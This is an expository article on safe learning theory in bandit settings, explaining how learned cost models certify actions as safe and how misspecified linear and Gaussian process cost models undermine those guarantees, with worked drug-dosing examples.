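# Safety guarantees for learning systems when harm lies outside the model class

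## How a learned cost model certifies an action as safe

Safe learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies systems that learn by acting and must keep the harm of their actions below a fixed limit throughout. Examples include a trial that adjusts a drug dose from patient to patient and a program that manages electricity demand without overloading the grid. For several such systems, researchers have proved that, with high probability, the learner never takes an unsafe action. Their proofs assume that the true relation between actions and harm belongs to a given family of functions, such as all linear functions of some measured features. If it does not, the proofs no longer apply. This limitation matters beyond medicine and engineering because some proposals for limiting harm from advanced AI systems, and some methods for training language models, also rely on a learned estimate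 of harm.

The simplest setting for these proofs is a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses an action in each of many rounds and sees only that action's outcome. In the version with a cost, the learner receives in round t a set of available actions, each represented by a list of d numbers (its features). It plays one of them, xₜ, and observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, give the example of an app that sends notifications. The reward reflects the customer's engagement, and the cost depends on the chance that the customer tires of the messages and opts out.

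The *cost function* c(x) gives the true expected harm of each action x and is unknown to the learner. An action is safe if its cost is at most the *safety threshold* τ, and a *violation* is a round t in which the learner plays an action xₜ with c(xₜ) > τ. *Regret* is the total reward the learner loses compared with playing the best allowed action every round. A learner that always repeats one safe action commits no violations, but its regret usually grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

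### The model class

To do better, the learner has to draw conclusions about actions it has not tried. It does so through a *model class*, the set of functions it treats as possible. The problem is *realizable*, or well specified, when the true cost function belongs to the model class, and *misspecified* when it does not. The *misspecification level* ε is the largest gap, over all actions, between the true function and the closest member of the class:

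ε = min over f in the class of ( max over x of |c(x) − f(x)| )

Suppose a drug is harmless up to half the maximum dose, and its toxicity then rises linearly to 1 at the full dose. If the model class contains only straight lines through the origin, the best of them has slope 2/3. It overestimates toxicity by 1/3 at the half dose and underestimates it by 1/3 at the full dose, so ε = 1/3.

### Three kinds of safety guarantee

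"Safe" has several meanings in this literature, and a theorem about one of them may give nothing on another.

The strictest guarantee is *no violation in any round*, which means the probability that c(xₜ) ≤ τ in every round is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small failure probability fixed in advance. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, call this hard enforcement.

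A *limit on total violation*, which the same paper calls *soft enforcement*, is weaker. It adds up the amounts by which the learner exceeds the threshold and requires the sum to grow more slowly than the number of rounds T. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) and *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) both count a round below the threshold as zero, so a cautious round cannot offset a dangerous one. Older "knapsack" formulations lack this rule, and Gangrade and Saligrama point out that a learner can then "bank" safety early and use it later on risky, high-reward actions. Even with the rule, a bound of order √T allows a total excess in the thousands over a million rounds if the constants are at all large, and it does not control how that excess is distributed across rounds.

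The remaining kind is a *constraint on expected cost*. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that draws its action at random from a policy, and only the policy's average cost has to stay at or below τ. One of the paper's simulations has four actions with costs 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.2, a policy that plays the 0.5 action 40% of the time and the zero-cost action otherwise has an average cost of exactly 0.2, so it satisfies the constraint even though 40% of its plays exceed the threshold.

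All of these guarantees concern c, which is an average over the noise. A patient can suffer a toxic reaction to a dose whose expected toxicity is acceptable. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) therefore require the realized cost to stay below τ with probability 1 − δ in each round. Their condition adds a margin for the noise to the mean cost, and both scale up with the dose.

### Certification step by step

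Suppose the cost is linear, so c(x) = ⟨x, μ⟩ is a weighted sum of the features x with unknown weights μ. The standard procedure is then as follows.

1. **Start from something safe.** The learner has a *safe fallback action* x₀, an action it knows in advance to be safe and can always take. Some papers derive a small safe region instead. If the weight vector has length at most S, then every action with ‖x‖ ≤ τ/S costs at most τ.

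2. **Fit the weights.** From the past actions xₛ and observed costs Cₛ, the learner computes the regularized least-squares estimate μ̂ₜ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σ Cₛxₛ, where Vₜ = λI + Σ xₛxₛᵀ. The matrix Vₜ records how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space, and λ > 0 is a small constant that keeps it invertible.

3. **Build a confidence bound.** This is an interval, computed from data, that contains the true value with a stated probability if its assumptions hold. For action x the interval is ⟨x, μ̂ₜ⟩ ± βₜwₜ(x). Here wₜ(x) = √(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x) is small for actions that resemble those already played, and

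 βₜ = R√( d log( (1 + (t − 1)L²/λ) / δ ) ) + √λ S

 with R the scale of the noise and L the greatest length of an action vector.

4. **Certify.** The *certified safe set* contains the actions whose upper confidence bound on cost does not exceed the threshold: ⟨x, μ̂ₜ⟩ + βₜwₜ(x) ≤ τ.

5. **Play and update.** Among certified actions the learner plays the one with the highest *upper* bound on reward, then returns to step 2 with one more observation. As data accumulate the intervals shrink, and the certified set tends to grow.

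For example, suppose the action is a dose between 0 and 1, the true cost is 0.8 times the dose, and τ = 0.5, so doses up to 0.625 are safe. A learner that knows only that the slope is at most 2 can start at 0.25. With R = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring random variation from the noise, a hundred rounds at that dose extend the certified set to about 0.43, although no one has yet received more than 0.25. A hundred more rounds at 0.43 extend it to about 0.51.

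### The line that uses realizability

The proof of safety is short. For any certified action,

c(x) = ⟨x, μ⟩ = ⟨x, μ̂ₜ⟩ + ⟨x, μ − μ̂ₜ⟩ ≤ ⟨x, μ̂ₜ⟩ + βₜwₜ(x) ≤ τ.

The last inequality is the certification rule. The one before it comes from a theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie within the ellipsoid of radius βₜ around the estimate, in all rounds at once. Their argument starts by substituting

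**Cₛ = ⟨xₛ, μ⟩ + ξₛ**

into the least-squares formula, where ξₛ is noise with mean zero. This is the line that uses realizability. After the substitution the error of the estimate splits into two pieces:

μ̂ₜ − μ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σ ξₛxₛ − λVₜ⁻¹μ

The second piece comes from regularization and contributes the √λ S term in βₜ. The first piece contains only noise, and Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) prove in full the theorem that bounds it in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*. The theorem holds however the learner chooses its actions, provided each choice depends only on the past, and it does not assume a linear cost.

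Suppose the true cost is c(x) = ⟨x, μ⟩ + h(x), where h is the part that no linear function captures. None of these papers has a theorem for this case, so what follows is an inference from the algebra. The sum in the first piece gains the terms h(xₛ)xₛ, which the noise theorem does not cover because they do not have mean zero. The safety proof also gains an h(x) at its start, because c(x) no longer equals ⟨x, μ⟩. The stated probability of 1 − δ is then unproven unless the learner widens its bounds to allow for ε. In the dosing example, a toxicity that jumps at 0.3 does not show up in data from 0.25, so the learner would still certify 0.43. The small starting region from step 1 also follows from linearity, so it is no better protected. If engineers know from long use that a fallback action is safe, that knowledge does not depend on the model class.

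The safety proof uses only the upper side of the confidence bound. For each action the learner plays, the number it compares with τ must be at least the true cost, but the estimate itself can be badly wrong. Accuracy matters for regret, because a learner that greatly overstates costs never certifies the good actions. The misspecification level ε does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates. In the earlier example, the best line overstates the cost by 1/3 at the half dose, which only reduces reward, and understates it by 1/3 at the full dose, which could injure a patient.

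### The theorems and what they assume

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, gave an early version of this result for linear bandits. The cost depends on the same unknown weights as the reward, through a known matrix, and the learner never observes the cost directly. They assume noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, known limits on the lengths of the weight and action vectors, bounded mean rewards, a positive threshold, and a convex set of actions with the origin in its interior. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first plays random actions from the small starting region, then switches to certified actions. With high probability, every action is safe. The regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the best safe action lies strictly below the threshold and the learner knows by how much. If there is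 no such margin, or the learner doesn't know it, the regret bound weakens to order T^(2/3).

Pacchiano and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the cost its own weights and noisy signal. It keeps the assumptions on noise and boundedness, but replaces the condition on the origin with a known safe action x₀ of known cost c₀ < τ. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified policy satisfies the expected-cost constraint in every round. It also gives regret of order d√T/(τ − c₀). The 2024 paper extends the method to the strict guarantee for each individual action. This requires action sets that are star-convex around x₀, meaning the learner can always move part of the way from x₀ towards any other action.

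Both groups build linearity into the definition of the problem rather than listing it among their numbered assumptions, so a reader who checks the assumptions one by one can easily miss it.

The margin τ − c₀ appears in the regret because the best action may lie outside the certified set for a long time. The learner compensates by being more optimistic about reward, and it needs more optimism the closer the fallback action's cost is to the threshold. Part of this regret is unavoidable, since Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret at least of order (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)² on some problem, where r₀ is the reward of the fallback action. The algorithm in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) instead chooses a promising direction from an optimistic set and then scales the action down until it is certified.

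| Work | What stays under the threshold | Starting knowledge | Regret, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | Cost of every action | Small safe region around the origin | √T with a known margin at the best action, otherwise T^(2/3) |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020 | Average cost of every policy | Safe action with cost c₀ | d√T/(τ − c₀) |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, 2024 | Cost of every action | Safe action with cost c₀ and reward r₀ | (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) d√T |
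| Hutchinson and colleagues | Cost of every action | Small safe region around the origin | d√T/τ |

### Why the learner needs a fallback

A guarantee that covers the first round must hold before the learner has any data, which is why Pacchiano and colleagues call a known safe action "absolutely necessary". The learner doesn't need to know the action's exact cost, because it can play the action repeatedly until it has a cautious estimate of the margin, though this adds some regret. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a similar rule, in which the learner explores only once the safe action's certified margin is at least three times a measure of the remaining uncertainty. Some problems have a built-in safe action, such as a dose of zero in Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, which has zero cost. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016)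 uses a company's existing strategy as the fallback. The learner returns to it whenever the optimistic action could push total reward below a set fraction of what the existing strategy would have earned.

Without a known safe action to fall back on, only the weaker guarantees are available. One of Gangrade and Saligrama's algorithms assumes only that some safe action exists, and it keeps both regret and total violation to order √(d³T). They also prove that no algorithm can make both smaller than order √T.

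A fallback is not enough for safe exploration. Pacchiano and colleagues observe that the strict guarantee is unachievable in the plain multi-armed bandit, where the actions share no features. Playing the safe action there gives no information about the others, so the learner can discover another action's cost only by trying it and risking a violation. Safe exploration requires a model class that lets the learner use evidence from tried actions to estimate the costs of untried ones. A designer who drops the model-class assumption to avoid misspecification therefore loses the guarantee as well.

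### Smooth functions and sequences of actions

Kernel methods and Gaussian process models replace the linear functions with a much larger class. A kernel is a formula for how strongly the costs of two actions resemble each other, and a Gaussian process uses it to give every action a predicted cost and a standard deviation. The upper bound is the prediction plus a multiple of that deviation. Algorithms such as SafeOpt start from tested actions and gradually certify similar ones. Instead of linearity, these methods assume a known upper limit on the *RKHS norm*, a measure of how rough the cost function is relative to the chosen kernel. Realizability now means that the kernel suits the problem and that the limit is high enough. Hutchinson and colleagues note that safe Gaussian process methods cover more functions than linear ones, but typically assume that the best action is not exactly at the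 threshold.

In a constrained Markov decision process, each action also affects the learner's next state, and the constraint usually applies to a policy's expected total cost over a whole episode. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) builds its method up from a safe linear bandit and assumes a strictly safe policy where the bandit assumes a safe action. If the learner does not know how states follow one another, it must estimate that too, and its bound on a policy's cost must cover errors in both the predicted states and the estimated cost of each step.

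## Linear cost models: how a small error grows

As before, the true cost is c(x) = ⟨x, μ⟩ + h(x), but ⟨x, μ⟩ is now the linear function closest to the truth, and |h(x)| ≤ ε for every x. A designer who knows ε can work out how wrong the learner's predictions may become and widen the confidence bound to match. Depending on which actions the learner has already tried, a model error of 0.02 can lead to a prediction error of about 0.02 or one ten times larger.

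### Widening the confidence bound

A least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of past costs. The cost from round s enters the prediction for action x with weight xᵀVₜ⁻¹xₛ, and that cost now contains h(xₛ) as well as the linear part and the noise. The unmodelled part therefore shifts the prediction by Σ h(xₛ) xᵀVₜ⁻¹xₛ. In the worst case every term pushes in the same direction, which gives

|Σ h(xₛ) xᵀVₜ⁻¹xₛ| ≤ ε Σ |xᵀVₜ⁻¹xₛ| ≤ ε√t wₜ(x).

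The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: a sum of t numbers is at most √t times the square root of the sum of their squares, and here that root is at most wₜ(x). Noise and regularization contribute βₜwₜ(x) as before, and the new action has an unmodelled part of its own, h(x). Altogether,

**|c(x) − ⟨x, μ̂ₜ⟩| ≤ (βₜ + ε√t) wₜ(x) + ε.**

*Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) widens its confidence region by this ε√t term, and *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of the same form. Both papers are about reward, but the algebra is the same for cost.

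More data does not remove the new term. When a learner keeps repeating the same mix of actions, wₜ(x) shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. The noise term βₜwₜ(x) then tends to zero, because βₜ grows extremely slowly. In the new term, the factor √t cancels the 1/√t in wₜ(x), leaving ε times a constant. Averaging removes noise because noise takes a fresh value each time, but it does not remove h(x), which is the same whenever the learner repeats x.

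### A worked example with three doses

Suppose a drug comes in doses 0, 0.2 and 1, with true costs 0.12, 0.176 and 0.60 (the illness causes some symptoms even at dose 0). The safety threshold is 0.5, and the model class contains all straight lines with an intercept. The closest line, 0.1 + 0.48x, misses each cost by exactly 0.02, so ε = 0.02. Its predicted cost for the full dose is 0.58, correctly above the threshold.

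The learner is not given that line, only the information that doses 0 and 0.2 are safe. It divides its observations equally between them. Apart from noise, the line through the costs at those two doses is 0.12 + 0.28x, which predicts a cost of 0.40 at the full dose, where the true cost is 0.60.

The prediction at dose 1 equals five times the cost at dose 0.2 minus four times the cost at dose 0. The two errors of 0.02 have opposite signs, so together they shift the prediction by (5 + 4) × 0.02 = 0.18. The error at the full dose adds the remaining 0.02. The table shows the upper confidence bounds at the full dose for R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, S = 1 and δ = 0.05. It ignores random variation from the noise.

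| Observations | Ordinary upper bound | Widened upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 100,000 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

With 1,000 observations, the ordinary bound is already slightly below the true cost, but the learner still rejects the full dose. With 10,000, it certifies a dose that breaches the threshold by 0.1. The extra data made the learner more dangerous because it removed the uncertainty about noise that had prevented the learner from certifying the dose. The widened bound levels off just above 0.60, so a learner using it never certifies the full dose.

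A better estimator would not help. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) measure amplification as the largest value a linear function can reach on any action if it stays between −1 and 1 on the actions the learner has tried. For doses 0 and 0.2, that value is 9. If both doses showed a cost of zero, their argument implies that the cost at the full dose could be anything from −0.20 to 0.20, so no method could guarantee an error below 0.20.

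The amplification can be far worse. Lattimore and colleagues test LinUCB, the standard algorithm that plays the action with the highest upper bound on reward. For the first half of the rounds, the only available actions have features (ε, 0) or (0, ε). The true weights are (1/2, −1/2), but errors of size ε reverse the sign of both observed rewards, so the learner's weights approach (−1/2, 1/2). In the second half, it chooses between (2, 1), with reward 1/2, and (0, 0), with reward 0. It predicts −1/2 for the better action, an error of 1 however small ε is, and never tries that action if the first half was long enough. If the rewards were costs, the learner would confidently understate a cost by 1.

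### The best that a choice of actions can do

In the dosing example, the error grew because all the data came from one end of the range. If the learner had split its observations between doses 0 and 1, no prediction in between would have been off by more than 0.04. Lattimore and colleagues ask how much choosing actions well helps in general, when there are k actions with d features each and the rewards lie within ε of a linear function.

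A *design* ρ gives each action a share of the observations. The matrix G(ρ) = Σ ρ(a)aaᵀ describes how well those shares cover the feature space. Apart from regularization, √t wₜ(x) equals √(xᵀG(ρ)⁻¹x), so a good design keeps this number small for every action. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, if the actions span the feature space, the best design, called an *optimal design*, brings the largest value of xᵀG(ρ)⁻¹x down to exactly d. If a largest value of 2d is acceptable, about 4d log log d + 16 distinct actions are enough.

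Putting this into the earlier inequality gives an error of at most ε + ε√(2d) on every action, including those the learner has never tried. The bound does not depend on the number of actions. A learner that picks the action with the highest prediction loses at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)) compared with the best action. Van Roy and Dong derive a similar guarantee in a different way in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019).

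The factor √d looks like a weakness of the proof, but Lattimore and colleagues show that it is close to unavoidable. For some sets of features, finding an action within δ of the best (δ here is a loss in reward) takes at least

½ exp( (d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

trials. With 801 features, a loss of up to about 82ε costs roughly 6,100 trials by the design method. Bringing the loss down to 2ε can take 36 billion.

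### One harmful action among a million

The lower bound comes from a construction in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which Lattimore and colleagues carry over to bandits. It relies on the fact that a high-dimensional space with d dimensions has at most d directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more at nearly right angles. If d is at least 8 log(k)/ε², there are k vectors of length 1 whose pairwise inner products all lie between −ε and ε.

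If these vectors are the features of k actions, and a is the feature vector of one of them, the linear function with weights a gives that action the value 1 and every other action a value between −ε and ε. This function is therefore within ε of a reward function that is 1 at that action and 0 at all others. Any of the k actions could be the rewarded one, and trying an unrewarded action rules out only that action, so the learner needs (k + 1)/2 trials on average to find the rewarded action.

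Neither paper considers a cost constraint, but the construction applies directly to one. With a million actions and ε = 0.1, it requires d of about 11,000. Every action costs 0 in a harmless world, while in a harmful world one action costs 1 and the rest cost 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the harmful action is a serious violation. Linear functions fit both worlds to within 0.1, and every observation is the same in both until the learner tries the harmful action.

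Even one bad action in a million is a non-negligible risk if the learner is looking for reward. Suppose the reward is exactly linear with weights a, so the action that may be harmful earns 1 and no other action earns more than 0.1. The learner can work out these weights from the rewards of harmless actions. It estimates zero cost for every action, so once its ordinary confidence interval is narrow enough, it certifies the harmful action as safe and plays it.

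A learner that allows for ε = 0.1 avoids this outcome but gives up a lot of reward when the suspect action is harmless. To be safe with probability 1 − δ in the harmful world, it may try the action with probability at most δ. The same limit applies in the harmless world, because the two worlds look identical until the learner tries the action. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner in the harmless world gives up at least 0.9 of reward in every round, even though the action is safe and the cost function is exactly linear. This trade-off holds for every algorithm, because none can tell the two worlds apart without trying the action.

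Such features need not be contrived. Du and colleagues report that almost all feature extractors produce a hard case in their construction, and Lattimore and colleagues note that random directions on a sphere have a fair chance of working. Both results describe the worst reward function for those features, so they do not show that real costs tend to have a single spike that the features cannot represent.

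Ordinary prediction does not amplify the error in this way. If a model's training and test cases come from the same distribution, its average squared error after n observations is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on ε². Du and colleagues attribute the difference to distribution mismatch, since the distribution on which a learner must be accurate is not known in advance when it chooses its own actions. A cost model can therefore pass a test on randomly drawn actions and still be badly wrong about the one action an optimizer selects. In the million-action example, a random test of 10,000 actions has a 99% chance of finding no error.

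### Why a safe learner may not get a good design

The √d guarantee assumes that the learner can try any action, but a learner confined to safe actions, such as the one Amani and colleagues study, cannot. Optimal designs favour extreme actions, selecting only those on the boundary of the smallest ellipsoid, centred on the origin, that contains all the actions. In the dosing example, the optimal design gives half the patients the full dose, which the learner has to avoid.

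A learner can still compute an optimal design over the actions it has certified. This limits how much the error is amplified inside the certified set, but the amplification can be much larger for an action well outside it. Small steps reduce the problem where intermediate actions exist. Suppose every dose between 0 and 1 is available and the learner has observed doses 0 and b many times. By the same algebra as before, the prediction at a higher dose x can be off by at most 2εx/b. With b = 0.2, jumping to dose 1 risks an error of 10ε, while moving to 0.22 risks only 2.2ε. The learner can collect data at 0.22 and continue from there until it comes within a few multiples of ε of the threshold.

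Taking small steps does not help in the million-action construction. Each action is nearly at right angles to all the others, so none is an intermediate step between two others.

### Regret that grows in every round

Most of the theory measures the effect of misspecification in regret. It adds a term proportional to T to the usual √T term, or about ε√d of extra regret per round. *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) obtains such a bound even when the loss function changes adversarially from round to round.

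| Work | Regret, up to logarithmic factors | Must the learner know ε? |
|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and colleagues, fixed set of actions | √(dT) + ε√d T | No |
| Lattimore and colleagues, changing sets of actions | d√T + ε√d T | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues, one learner | d√T + ε√d T | Yes |
| *Bypassing the Simulator* | d²√T + ε√d T | No |

The algorithm for a fixed set of actions works in phases. In each phase it plays a near-optimal design over the remaining actions, fits the weights and discards the actions that look clearly worse than the best. Model error may cause it to discard the best action, but some action nearly as good always survives. Lattimore and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithms, for problems with about as many actions as rounds.

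Chan and colleagues write that "the cost of misspecification is high". If we ignore constants and logarithms, ε√d·T overtakes d√T after about d/ε² rounds, which is 100,000 rounds for ten features and ε = 0.01. After that, a designer may do better with a richer set of features, even though it takes longer to learn.

### Linear regret without violations

A loss in every round is not a violation in every round, because a learner can also lose reward by being careful. Suppose the learner knows ε and certifies an action only if

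⟨x, μ̂ₜ⟩ + (βₜ + ε√t) wₜ(x) + ε ≤ τ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the widened bound ensures that the left side is at least c(x) for all actions and rounds at once, so every certified action is safe. The papers on misspecification have no cost constraint, so this result is an inference, but it uses only their confidence bounds and the usual certification rule. The learner still needs an independently known fallback action, and S must now limit the length of the weights of the closest linear function.

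The stricter test can reduce the learner's reward because some safe actions may never pass it. If the best action is among them, the learner loses reward in every round. The extra term is very large in the million-action example, where even an optimal design gives ε√d of about 10.5 and costs range only from 0 to 1.

The formula can also be more cautious than necessary. If the learner plays one good action thousands of times, √t keeps growing while wₜ(x) hardly changes for actions in other directions, so the upper bounds for those actions rise. Lattimore and colleagues use the sharper sum ε Σ |xᵀVₜ⁻¹xₛ| in place of ε√t wₜ(x), but it is slow to compute. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a run of 10,000 rounds took more than seven hours.

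Their own remedy is to fit the weights only to informative rounds, where wₜ for the played action exceeds a cutoff Γ. However long the learner runs, there are at most on the order of d/Γ² such rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so the error term stops growing. In their simulation, with 16 features, 100 actions and ε = 0.02, a cutoff of 0.05 reduced average regret from 405 to 236, but a cutoff of 0.13 discarded too much data and raised it to about 1,790. A safe learner could select its data this way. It could also keep the lowest upper bound it has computed for each action, because the bounds hold simultaneously in all rounds.

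All of this depends on knowing ε. Two of the algorithms in the table achieve their regret without knowing it, but a safe learner needs a limit on ε before it tries a new action, because its first play may violate the safety constraint. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) proves a related result for learners that search for good actions. Once the permitted error exceeds a finite level that depends on the problem, the minimum amount of data they need is the same as if the features carried no information. Knowing that a model is misspecified, without a limit on the error, is then effectively the same as having no model, so a safe learner cannot certify any untried action.

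Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) prove in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* that any algorithm that is optimal for perfectly linear problems can have linear regret when the linear model is wrong about only a few actions, even if it fits the rest well.

### Errors that do less damage

The level ε measures only the largest error, wherever it occurs. A reward learner mainly needs to be accurate about the best actions, and several papers use this fact to avoid the linear term.

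Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, introduced *gap-adjusted misspecification*. Let r(x) be the true reward and r* its highest value. The condition is that some linear function f satisfies

|f(x) − r(x)| ≤ ρ (r* − r(x)) for every action x, with ρ < 1.

The model may be far off for poor actions but must be exact at the best one, so f and r have the same best action and the same highest value. Under this condition, the misspecification error in each round is at most ρ times that round's regret. If ρ is small enough, the proof can absorb this error into the regret it already bounds, and total regret stays of order √T.

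*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that unmodified LinUCB achieves this if ρ is below roughly 1/(d√log T), and that a phased algorithm needs only ρ ≤ 1/(16√d). It also allows f to differ from r by a constant shift. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) treats the model error as corruption of the observed rewards, so that existing algorithms for corrupted data can be reused, and gives a specialized algorithm with the optimal rate. The permitted errors are still small. With 100 features, 1/(16√d) is 0.00625, so an action whose reward is 0.5 below the best may have an error of only about 0.003.

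*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) allows much larger errors, provided the fitted model always ranks the best action first. In one example, two actions have rewards 20 and 18, and the model predicts 3θ and θ for them, where θ is a single learned weight. The best choice of θ misses both rewards by 8.5, over four times the difference between them. But the learner's estimate of θ is positive whatever mix of the two actions it observes, so it always prefers the better action. The paper proves that unmodified LinUCB has regret of order √T whenever the true rewards have this property.

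A safe learner can rank actions correctly and still certify an unsafe one. In another of their examples, the values are 20 and 3, with the same model. Suppose these values are costs, the safety threshold is 10, and the learner has tried only the action with cost 3. It estimates θ = 3 and predicts a cost of 9 for the other action. The learner ranks the two correctly, but it certifies the action with a true cost of 20 because the predicted cost is below the threshold.

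The natural counterpart for safety replaces the distance from the best reward with the distance from the threshold. None of these papers states it, so it is an inference. Suppose some linear function f satisfies

|f(x) − c(x)| ≤ ρ |c(x) − τ| for every action x, with ρ < 1.

The value f(x) is above τ exactly when c(x) is, so f classifies every action correctly as safe or unsafe, however large its errors are far from the threshold.

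The learner may fail to find such a function even when one exists. The three doses meet the condition with ρ = 0.2, since the closest line has an error of 0.02 at the full dose, whose cost is 0.1 above the threshold. The learner still predicted a cost of 0.40 for that dose and certified it. In the reward problem, a learner plays better actions as it improves, and the model is more accurate for those actions. A safe learner instead starts well below the threshold, where this condition permits the largest errors, and extrapolates towards the actions where accuracy matters most.

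For a learner that uses ordinary confidence bounds, an unsafe action's distance from the threshold has to exceed the amplified error. Under a near-optimal design and without noise, a margin of more than ε(1 + √(2d)) for every unsafe action is enough. For the three doses this is 0.06, less than the actual margin of 0.1, so an optimal design would have revealed that the full dose is unsafe, though by giving it to half the patients.

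## Kernel and Gaussian process models: what happens when the assumed smoothness is wrong

A designer who doubts that costs are linear can use a kernel method. The best-known kernel-based safe learner is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced in 2015. Engineers have since used SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors and legged robots, and for deep brain stimulation. SafeOpt's safety proof depends on the choice of kernel and on B, the assumed upper limit on the unknown function's RKHS norm.

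### How SafeOpt certifies an action

A common kernel is the squared exponential, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²). It equals 1 when two actions are the same and falls to 0.61 when they are one *length scale* ℓ apart. Choosing a long length scale means assuming that costs change slowly.

The original algorithm keeps a performance score above a minimum. The steps below reverse the sign, so the learner keeps a cost below τ.

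1. **Start from known safe actions.** As in the linear case, the learner needs at least one.

2. **Fit the Gaussian process.** From the observed costs yₜ, the learner computes a predicted cost and a standard deviation for every action:

 μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹yₜ

 σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹kₜ(x)

 Here Kₜ holds the kernel values between all pairs of tried actions, and kₜ(x) holds those between x and each tried action.

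3. **Build the confidence bound.** The interval is μₜ(x) ± βₜσₜ(x), with

 βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

 The second term covers noise. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds it has computed so far for each action.

4. **Certify.** SafeOpt also assumes a limit M on how steeply the cost can rise. A new action x′ joins the safe set if some certified action x has an upper bound of at most τ − M·|x − x′|. The variant in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops M and certifies any action whose own upper bound is at most τ.

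5. **Choose the next action.** The learner considers two groups of certified actions: those that could still turn out to be the best, and those that could enlarge the safe set if their cost proved low. It plays the action with the widest interval in either group.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves safety by induction. The starting actions are safe, and each step adds only safe actions if the bounds hold. The proof no longer applies once a bound is wrong, and SafeOpt relies heavily on its bounds because it keeps returning to the edge of the safe set, where the most uncertain actions usually lie.

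B appears in βₜ because a function with norm B can differ from the prediction by up to Bσₜ(x), even without noise. Suppose noise is negligible, τ = 0.5, and the learner has seen one action with a cost of 0.1. For a new action half a length scale away, the predicted cost is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.47. With B = 1, the upper bound is 0.56, so the learner rejects the new action. With B = 0.8, the bound is 0.46, and the variant without M certifies the action. But a cost function with norm 1 can pass through the observed point and reach 0.56 at the new action.

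### Three ways to be misspecified

The model class consists of all functions whose norm, for the chosen kernel, is at most B. The true cost function may lie outside this class because B is too small. Suppose the kernel is right, but the true norm is 10 and the designer sets B = 2.5. Multiplying the true function by 1/4 gives a function in the class, so the error ε is at most three quarters of the largest cost, which is a very weak bound.

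Alternatively, the designer may have chosen **the wrong kernel or length scale**. For example, a cost shaped like a single bump, exp(−x²/2ℓ²), has norm 1 for the squared exponential kernel with the same ℓ. If the designer assumes a length scale r times as long, Fourier transforms give a norm of 1/√(r√(2 − r²)), which is 1.9 at r = 1.4. Once r reaches √2, about 1.41, the norm is infinite and the bump is outside the kernel's function space. A length scale that is too short keeps the bump in the space but can also raise its norm, to 1.9 at r = 0.2.

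Finally, the true function may lie **outside the space**, so that no finite B is enough. Functions in the squared exponential space are so smooth that their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. None can stay exactly flat up to half the maximum dose and then rise, as the toxicity did in the first drug example. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) points out that even functions drawn from the Gaussian process are, with high probability, too rough to belong to the space of its own kernel.

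### Why a universal kernel is not enough

The squared exponential kernel is *universal*, meaning that over a bounded range of actions, functions in its space can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. However, as Bogunovic and Krause note, the approximation needs a suitably large B, and how large depends on the unknown function, so universality alone does not make ε effectively zero.

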